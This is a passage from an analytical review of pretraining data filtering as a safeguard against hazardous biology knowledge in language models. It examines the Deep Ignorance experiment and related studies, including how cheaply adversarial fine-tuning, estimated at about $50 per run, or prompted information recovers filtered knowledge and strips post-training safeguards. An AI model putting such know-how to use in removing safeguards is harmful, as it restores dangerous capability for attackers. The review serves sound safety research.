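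In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed the practices of leading developers more generally in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which followed a speech by the Prime Minister at the United Nations in September. The introduction does not mention filtering. AISI was concerned that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing AI, especially as risks now emerge during development itself. It proposed to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and said it was not trying to mandate requirements. Even if filtering became part of such best practice, developers could ignore it unless someone else made it binding.

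Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) called stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, although the institute's test had found that its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. This is the only post listed in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* with filtering in its title. Most of the others, going back to early 2024, are about measuring what models can do, breaking their safeguards or monitoring AI agents, so filtering appears to be a small part of the institute's published work.

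### Institutes that mainly measure models

AISI both develops safeguards and tests models, but the international network it belongs to has a narrower purpose. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the network focuses on strengthening the science behind AI evaluation, and its published consensus covers automated tests of what models can do. Because the network could publish on evaluation for years without taking a position on how developers should choose their training data, its documents are poor evidence of what its members think about filtering.

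The US centre's work with developers has also concentrated on testing and security. According to NIST, the centre and the UK institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' AI systems and improve how they measure security. Both companies then described improvements they had made as a result. This work can make a finished system harder to attack, but it does not show whether the centre favours removing hazardous material before training.

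The network wrote its July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators. Three of its members also published posts on related questions, which AISI summarised. Singapore's institute discussed how to test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test data on chemical and biological hazards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited time and money to start from the decision their test is meant to inform.

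Singapore's and Canada's questions would matter to anyone checking a filtered model, though none of these posts is about filtering. Singapore's distinction between a model and a system matters because a model that knows no virology when tested alone may do much better with a search tool. Canada's concern applies to the test questions. Published questions may reveal hazardous information, and they may also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

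Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Union also belong to the network. South Korea hosted the July meeting, and Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on best practice in evaluation. These activities also concern measurement, and they don't indicate whether these members support or oppose filtering.

Measurement bodies could still do a lot to establish how well filtering works. The network's guide already covers how to draw out a model's full ability, and for an open-weight model this should include fine-tuning it as an attacker might. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for such tests. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Researchers also measure the difficulty of an attack in different units, including training steps, amounts of text,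 computing power and human effort, so two groups' findings that a filter is hard to undo may not be comparable.

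## The experiment behind the tenfold claim

The Report's claim that filtering is ten times as effective as later safeguards rests on one experiment, and the tenfold figure compares how much fine-tuning the models withstood. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford used fine-tuning to try to teach language models the biology that a filter had kept out of their training data. These models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining. They still learned some of the missing biology, and the computing for one attack probably cost about $50. They could also use hazardous information included in the prompt.

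The team posted the study in August 2025, revised it in February 2026 and published it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The researchers used 24,453 scientific papers from WMDP, a public benchmark for hazardous knowledge, to show the filter what to remove. The papers cover subjects close to biological weapons but are fairly harmless themselves, so the team could be open about its methods and results.

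A language model extracted technical terms from these papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 of them. The list is broad, including the names of dangerous viruses but also "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine". The filter flagged every document containing at least two of the terms, which was roughly 35 million (8.42%) of about 410 million web documents.

In the full pipeline, a classifier then scored the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. The researchers set a very strict threshold of 0.0105, so a document had to score close to zero to be kept. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94% of the web documents.

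The two main filtered models made little use of the classifier. The "strong" filter used only the keyword list. The "weak" filter did the same for the main stage of training, then added the classifier for a shorter final stage, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The headline results therefore come largely from counting keywords. This method is crude, but the results are encouraging because a better filter might do as well while removing fewer documents.

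The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes the 8–9% as "only the relevant materials", which is hard to believe. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. More than a third of the documents in the larger test were threat-related, and the share on the open web must be far lower. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have cleared almost nine in ten of the flagged web documents, which also suggests that most of them were harmless.

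Even the most thorough version of the filtering, which applied both stages to all the data, added only 0.83% to the computing used for training.

### Models, control and rivals

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The control model was trained on unfiltered data. The others were trained on filtered data, with the same design, settings and amount of text, so the filter is the most likely reason for any difference in their knowledge. The computing contract for pretraining cost $476,000, so few groups outside large companies can afford such an experiment.

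The models were not very capable, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer about half of WMDP's biology questions. It scored 53%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, scored 72%. Filtering therefore had less hazardous knowledge to keep out than it would in the models people actually use.

For comparison, the team added post-training safeguards to the unfiltered model. One version used circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up. Circuit breaking had been the most resistant to tampering in earlier benchmarking. A second version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out hazardous answers and then trains the model against them.

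The team left out TAR, a method designed for tamper resistance, because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had held up poorly in earlier tests. The experiment therefore directly compares filtering with two versions of a single method.

### Questions that a model can guess

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions with four options each. Random guessing gets 25%, but always choosing the longest option gets 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the options.

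A model that knows no virology could therefore score well, which would make the filter look less effective than it is. To prevent this, the team dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the guessable questions and only 43% on the rest. In a separate test of 1,076 questions, the team hid the options and calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own.

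The table shows the scores before any attack. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and the last row gives the average score on MMLU and three tests of language and common sense.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Threat-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
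| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the options were shown. That lead could come from knowledge that slipped through the filter or from clues still in the remaining questions. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering with the options shown and slightly worse with them hidden, so filtering had no clear advantage before anyone tampered with the weights.

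The researchers also considered whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were worse at handling the multiple-choice format. They trained the control model and a filtered model further on about 99,000 harmless examples. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap remained, which suggests that the filtered model lacked the knowledge being tested.

The weak filter caused no visible loss of general ability, and the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. However, these tests would miss the most likely damage. The team measured harmless biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That is a sensible way to separate harmless from hazardous knowledge, but a vaccine researcher would care most about the subjects left out. The results don't support AISI's phrase "without side effects", and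 the researchers warn that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Each step updates a model's weights using a small batch of text. The papers were nearly ideal data for the attack, because the exam questions came from the same collection.

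According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a minor amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but as the researchers read their own curves, they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end. The paper plots these scores without printing the final values, so it is hard to say what share of the lost knowledge came back.

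Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues interpret the experiment differently in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, their October 2026 paper on AISI's test on protein models. They write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. But the attack stopped at 10,000 steps, and the researchers who ran it did not report a full recovery at that point.

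The two accounts may be using different baselines. EleutherAI reports in its summary that fine-tuning improved all the models, which would include the unfiltered one. A filtered model could therefore have matched the unfiltered model's original score while still trailing its new, higher score. In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues count a model as recovered once it matches an unfiltered model. Neither account makes clear which comparison it uses. The safest reading is that the filtered models regained a good part of what they had lost, and that nobody knows how much more fine-tuning would have closed the gap. AISI staff worked on both papers, so the disagreement is not between the institute and its critics.

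The result is clearer for fine-tuning on harmless text. When the team trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident, but it would not teach a filtered model virology that way.

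Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the attacker put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt. The researchers think other forms of tampering would probably extract more from their models than their own attacks did.

### What "ten times" measures

*Deep Ignorance* states in its abstract that filtering outperformed post-training safeguards "by over an order of magnitude". The comparison is of how much adversarial fine-tuning the models withstood. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, whereas the filtered models had not fully recovered after 10,000. The ratio is at least 20 against a safeguard that fails at 500 steps and at least 200 against one that fails at 50. The researchers did not calculate an exact figure, so "ten" is a cautious round number.

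The comparison with circuit breaking is fairly solid, because those models faced the same attack. Comparisons with other studies are looser. The longest earlier attack that the researchers list ran for 3,000 steps, but it used one example per step, while theirs used 16. Measured by steps multiplied by examples per step, their attack was only 2.5 times as large as the biggest earlier ones. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the unit, though these figures describe the attacks that researchers ran, which were sometimes longer than necessary.

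Later descriptions of the result differ on what improved tenfold. One of the most careful is in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a review of which safety research matters most.

| Source | Wording | Fit with the data |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Better than post-training baselines "by over an order of magnitude" | Good, if it refers to the amount of fine-tuning |
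| University of Oxford | "over ten times more effective than prior state-of-the-art methods" | Vague, because it omits the measure |
| UK AI Security Institute | "over 10x more effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning" | Good |
| The Report, 2026 edition | "prevent adversarial fine-tuning 10 times more effectively" | Poor, because filtering did not prevent fine-tuning or relearning |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | "over 10x more resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning" | Best, because it names what became harder |

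The Report's use of "prevent" may come from mixing two results. The researchers use the word for pretraining, where the filter keeps a model from picking up knowledge in the first place. But at that stage filtering did only about as well as circuit breaking. The tenfold advantage appeared only under fine-tuning, where filtering slowed the models' learning without stopping it.

The Oxford announcement has a similar problem. It quotes Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the filtered models' scores rose during the attack, so they evidently had some basis for learning the subject.

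### Ten times stronger and still cheap to undo

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack takes about 10 hours on an H200, a specialised AI chip, and costs $50 at $5 an hour. They start from the 17 hours on two H200s given in *Deep Ignorance*, which they take to cover all four fine-tuning runs. The wording in *Deep Ignorance* is ambiguous, and if each run took 17 hours on both chips, it would cost $170. The lower figure looks right because the *Deep Ignorance* team needed about 15,600 chip-hours to pretrain a model on 550 billion tokens. At that speed, a run of 305 million tokens would take under nine chip-hours.

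At $50 for 10,000 steps, an attacker would spend $2.50 to undo a safeguard that lasts 500 steps and $50 to undo one that lasts 20 times as long. Almost anyone who can afford $2.50 can also afford $50. *Deep Ignorance* makes the same point, noting that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run thousands.

The attack took little compute partly because it used only about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. The filtered model had already learned English, general science and some biology, so the attacker needed to supply only the missing specialist knowledge.

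Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the filtered models don't seem to have recovered fully after the $50 attack. The estimate is also for a small model. If the cost rises in proportion to size, the same attack on a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000, which might deter a curious individual but not an organised group. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of undoing a filter rose with model size in their protein models.

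The larger uncertainty comes from what the estimate omits. Maiwald and colleagues assume the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and they note that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Lack of skill is probably becoming less of an obstacle, because AI agents can now run much of a machine-learning experiment themselves.

Data may be a bigger cost than computing. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. From this, *Deep Ignorance* infers that good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars, plus considerable expert time. That would be hundreds of times the cost of the computing. The paper adds that hazardous material may be harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless stand-in.

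On the other hand, the $200,000 also paid for writing an exam, which an attacker does not need. The papers came from PubMed, a public database, so most of the work was choosing them. An attacker might also manage with a smaller or messier collection. The researchers did not determine how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the damage it does, so it is unclear whether the attack would cost closer to $50 or $50,000.

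EleutherAI's summary describes filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard rather than a tamper-robust one. According to the summary, the team did not expect it to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hoped it would be enough against attackers who have little data.

### Hazardous information in the prompt

To test how well filtered models use hazardous information in their prompts, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract. The closed-book test gave the models only the question, while the open-book test also gave them the abstract.

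The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book one. The open-book test was fairly easy, though, because the models received exactly the right passage, with nothing irrelevant or contradictory around it, and only had to pick one of four answers. Finding the right papers and combining them into a workable plan is much harder. The result shows that filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text it is given, but the experiment did not measure how much a filtered model with a search tool would help someone build a weapon.

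In a 2025 footnote, the researchers played down this risk, arguing that a model with a search tool would give an attacker limited extra help because the attacker could use the search tool directly. Kyle O'Brien, the study's other lead author, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he wrote that he had thought too much in terms of the chatbots of summer 2025. He pointed out that he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the right papers could still gain a lot from an agent that can work with those papers.

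Circuit breaking partly closes this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking did much worse on the open-book test, because the added training disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either safeguard alone. The researchers recommend defence in depth mainly for this reason.

For open-weight models, though, the defence that covers the filter's weakness is also the easiest to remove. When the team fine-tuned the models before giving them the abstracts, none of the defences held. A company that keeps its weights private can block fine-tuning. It could also use that weakness by giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use research only when the user is a trusted scientist.

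The team also tried adding false information, one of the ideas AISI listed as an open problem in August 2025. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors that did not form a consistent false belief.

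O'Brien now worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He thinks it should have put more weight on the finding that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. In his view, a robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous subject later or reasoning about it when someone supplies the information, and developers cannot build one by scaling up existing techniques.

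## The Report's caveats tested against other language-model studies

The International AI Safety Report supports filtering but cautions that filters make mistakes, may work poorly on simple behaviours such as offensive language, can make a model lose useful abilities, and are hard to apply to the huge datasets behind leading models. *Deep Ignorance* could not settle these points because it filtered only one subject at one model size.

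Other studies help test some of the Report's caveats. Harmful text that filters miss seems to matter a great deal, and research on filtering offensive language is a poor guide to filtering hazardous science. A narrow filter does little damage to a model's useful abilities, but it may not achieve much either. Whether these results hold for leading models is still disputed, partly because nobody has published a large enough experiment.

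### Missed text and wrong labels

Bengio and colleagues cite *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) on filtering errors. In that paper, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to catch descriptions of injuries in machine-written stories. The classifier screened a model's output rather than its training data, so the paper does not show how much a filter's mistakes affect a model trained on the remaining data.

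Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this more directly by trying to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities even without a filter. It is a reasonable stand-in because, like a dangerous subject, it overlaps with a neighbouring field that a developer would want to keep.

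Most filters, including the one in *Deep Ignorance*, keep or drop whole documents. This works badly for an article on hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella in one sentence, for example, because the filter must either drop a lot of harmless text or let the medical sentence through. A token-level filter scores each word fragment separately, so it can hide the medical words and keep the rest.

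Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering out medical words. Loss masking lets the model read the words but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them. Removal is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the training text.

One study compared token and document filters using models of 521 million parameters, trained on data from which the filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models trained with the token filter lost less biology knowledge than those trained with the document filter.

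The effect also grew with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

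These results came from a good classifier, though it disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random to imitate worse classifiers. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and each further increase did less additional harm. Real mistakes are less random. A classifier that fails to recognise one technique will probably miss most descriptions of it, which could matter more than the same number of scattered errors.

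A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. This removes nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this approach works better as models grow, but stricter filters also made their models worse in all areas. Aggressive filtering suits a company with plenty of data and computing power better than a small developer.

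Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a much bigger filtering failure in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They labelled only half of their training data, so their filter missed text on subjects such as virology and nuclear physics in the unlabelled half. The filtered models predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model did 85% of the way through its training. Removing half of the hazardous text therefore achieved far less than half of the intended effect.

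Bengio and colleagues mention the expense of filtering, citing a 2021 paper by Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, but a filter can be cheap to run. The one in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the cost of training, and the token classifiers were also cheap. Cost still makes good labels harder to get, because developers can't afford to run their most capable models over trillions of words. They rely instead on small classifiers that may understand the subject less well than the model being trained.

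Perfect labels would not entirely solve the problem either. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text about medicine, whereas a developer wants to remove the text that makes a model good at medicine, some of which may not look medical. The Report noted this gap in understanding in November 2025, and a year later the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still listed it among the reasons not to rely on filtering alone.

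### A smaller advantage for document filters

Rathi and Radford also attacked their models by fine-tuning them on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. For comparison, they attacked a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took three times as much and undoing document filtering took only one and a half times as much.

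The last figure matters because the Report's tenfold claim is about document filtering. The two results are compatible because *Deep Ignorance* used a different unlearning method, a different subject, larger models and a different measure of recovery. The RMU model regained much of its medical ability almost immediately and the rest more slowly, so counting the text needed for a full recovery makes unlearning look more robust than it is. The size of filtering's advantage depends on the filter, the rival method and the definition of recovery. The tenfold figure comes from one experiment and may not hold for other filters.

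### Offensive language

The November 2025 update (Bengio et al.) suggested that filtering may prevent complex harms better than simple ones such as offensive text. For offensive text, it cited *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That Harvard study addressed a slightly different question, whether removing toxic text makes a model easier or harder to control later.

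Li and colleagues trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% across the models, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so having less clean text could not explain any harm from adding the 4chan posts. They then applied several common methods of making a model less toxic.

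The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups. Steering pushes the model away from toxic language by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
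| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on clean data made the untreated model less toxic, but its toxicity score was still 41, which supports the Report's point that filtering does not eliminate the behaviour. More surprisingly, every treatment worked better on the model trained on 4chan data. Too much 4chan data was counterproductive, and a share of about 10% gave the best results with steering.

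Li and colleagues think that a model needs examples of toxicity to represent it distinctly. If a concept is rare in the training data, the model's representation of it may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so that suppressing one disturbs the others. They found this pattern in a tiny artificial model. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to internal activity also detected toxicity more accurately when the models had been trained on 4chan data.

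The finding is more useful for closed models than for open ones, because someone who downloads a model can leave the steering out and get the version that scores 49.5 rather than 41.4. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, although weak steering had very little effect.

This does not justify leaving weapons research in training data. The words that make up an insult appear all over the web, but a laboratory procedure depends on particular facts, such as quantities, temperatures and the order of steps, which a model is unlikely to get right if they were missing from its training data.

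Rathi and Radford give some evidence for this difference. They taught their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. If knowledge worked like toxicity, the filtered models should have found this task harder, because they had seen less medical text. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model learning to recognise toxicity has a harder task, because it has already seen the same words in harmless contexts.

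Document filtering gave a less encouraging result, because the model trained that way refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily give them different rules for different parts of a subject removed from their training data. Some of the problems Li and colleagues found with filtering toxicity may therefore also apply to filtering knowledge, at least with the kind of filter *Deep Ignorance* used.

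The Report's contrast between weapons and insults comes from comparing two experiments that used different models, filters and measures. Neither team filtered both kinds of text from the same data. The contrast is plausible, but the experiments do not show how large it is.

### What a filter costs in useful ability

The November update also warned of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but the papers it cited for this measured safeguards other than filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured the trade-off for filtering in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest.

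They first compared several kinds of classifier, from a simple list of hazardous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. They had no labelled documents, so a language model wrote some harmful and harmless ones for the test. Sonnet classified these best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly flagged documents. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team used the small model, and in one version had Sonnet check its results.

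The two-step version performed worst, because models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the machine-written test documents were too unlike real web pages. A developer who judged the filters only by their scores on labelled documents would have picked the wrong one and found out only after pretraining a model.

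Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it measures accuracy relative to the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, so two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained.

Both descriptions are correct, but a drop of 2.9 percentage points sounds negligible, while "33%" could suggest that the model became a third less dangerous, which a multiple-choice test can't show. The model's score was also low before filtering. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a larger effect, lowering scores on one test to about chance.

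Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, prose, programming, or school and university chemistry and biology questions. Mathematics results were noisy, improving at some filter settings and worsening at others. Chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive.

This is good evidence that a careful filter need not damage a model's general abilities. It is weaker evidence about whether filtering makes a model less useful to specialists. Answering exam questions on cell biology is very different from advising a virologist on an experiment, and a model that scored 33.7% on the hazardous questions before filtering probably wasn't much use to a virologist anyway. A more capable model would have more specialist ability that filtering could remove.

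The UK AI Security Institute cited the Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues alongside *Deep Ignorance* when it ranked filtering among the most important techniques for open-weight models. The two teams reached similar conclusions about ordinary abilities. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, which they left for future work. Their study therefore does not support the most important claim for open-weight models, that the knowledge stays missing after fine-tuning.

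### Hacking and ordinary programming

The Report's example of the trade-off is programming, where filtering faces a more basic problem than in biology because programmers routinely need the knowledge that attackers use. To fix a flaw in how a program handles memory, a programmer has to understand how the flaw arises and what an intruder could do with it. Most biologists never need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so model developers can at least try to remove the papers that explain it.

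Text that could help a model learn to hack is also widespread. Manuals explain how networks and operating systems work, and public records of software changes show which mistakes programmers corrected. A filter could remove finished attack programs and hacking tutorials, but a model that has learned to read code closely might work out many attacks for itself. Developers also train models on programming tasks after pretraining, and a filter on the pretraining data doesn't cover what models learn from those tasks.

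Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they tried to isolate, so their study is one of the few with any evidence on this. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the general training data. They measured how well the models predicted other cybersecurity papers. A model can do badly at that and still be good at finding flaws in software, so the result does not show that they removed hacking ability. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

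### Removing a subject for some users only

If the main drawback of filtering affects a small number of scientists, a developer could give them a different model. The obvious way is to train one model without virology data for the public and another with it for approved laboratories, but each combination of subjects needs its own pretraining run, which is far too expensive for a leading model.

Roland and colleagues, mostly from AE Studio with two from Anthropic, designed a method called GRAM that needs less compute. For every sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules are active and always learn from it, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. As a result, most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the modules. The developer can then switch them off for the public and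 leave them on for a vaccine laboratory.

They tested this on a model of 800 million parameters with four modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced roughly the same results as training five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. The modules also worked in combination, so the four allow 16 versions of the model.

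GRAM also handled missing labels better than ordinary filtering. When half the data had no labels, switching off a module left the model at the level that an unfiltered one reached after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for ordinary filtering. This result is promising because real labels are never complete. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers, but they have not confirmed this.

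For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the model, so an attacker would face much the same task as with a filtered model. Roland and colleagues found that the two kinds of model resisted fine-tuning about equally well, but their attack used only about half a million tokens, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times as many. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover some of the knowledge.

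The method would also complicate the training of a leading model, and Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives post-training. They measured only how well the models predicted text. Still, the Report treats lost ability as affecting every user, whereas a company that controls access to its model may be able to use this method to keep the knowledge available to users who need it. A developer of open-weight models cannot do this, because any downloadable version it gives to approved scientists can leak.

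### From small models to leading ones

Published experiments on filtering use models far smaller than commercial ones. Rathi and Radford used models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion, and the *Deep Ignorance* team up to 6.9 billion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives as the main reasons that such experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results. It also suggests that developers share filters for material such as weapons protocols, since no company benefits from having it in its data. Sharing would spread the cost of building a filter, but each developer would still have to test how the filter affects its own models.

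The trend in small models favours filtering, since both scaling studies found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from any text. Larger models gain more from specialist material, so they lose more when it is filtered out.

Filtered models still improve at the removed subject as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap widens. If a developer quadrupled the computing used for training every year and the thirtyfold slowdown from document filtering stayed constant, filtering would delay a given level of medical knowledge by about two and a half years. The 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal would delay it by a little over six years. The slowdown grew with model size in the experiments, so the real delays might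 be longer. But safety depends on whether a model can help with a weapon, and a filtered leading model might still be better at the removed subject than a small unfiltered one.

Like Casper and colleagues, Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through, which would reverse the trend. A few examples found by a search tool might have the same effect. Undoing a filter took a smaller share of the original training effort in their larger models, but the dollar cost of an attack could still rise. Small experiments cannot show which of these effects will dominate.

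### Anthropic's doubts and O'Brien's reply

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of its pretraining data. He agreed that filtering is attractive, because jailbreaks and stolen weights would matter much less if a model lacked the knowledge. But removing only the most specific information had little effect on what Anthropic's models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

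Wei expected the problem to get worse as models do more of their own research, because a model can look up what it never learned. Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of material and did not find it reassuring enough. It preferred classifiers that check requests and answers while people use the model, and it can update these classifiers when someone finds a new way around them. Wei allowed that filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses, such as research on how to keep AI systems under control.

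Kyle O'Brien, a lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account in a forum reply but thought it left out too much to settle the question. Wei had not reported how much harmless knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, or whether the filter was a simple word list or something more careful. Wei also left unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

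O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had used to replace the deleted documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing filtered documents with extra general biology material prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A company that skipped this step could easily overestimate the damage that filtering has to cause. But O'Brien agreed that it would be hard to remove a narrow subject precisely with crude filtering.

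The study by Chen and colleagues makes Wei's account more believable. They presented their result as a success, but their fairly targeted filter removed only a third of the measurable knowledge, which is consistent with "little effect". Anthropic may have changed its mind about how large an effect is enough without finding anything that contradicted the earlier result. But Wei gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can check how bad the trade-off was.

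The argument about research tools is stronger, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's unpublished results. If a model can find and understand the papers filtered out of its training data, the developer needs to control what it does with them, and a monitor good enough to do that might make the filter unnecessary. Rathi and Radford partly answer this: a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason about it at length, which gives a monitor more text to check for problems. This helps only if the model writes its reasoning down and someone monitors it.

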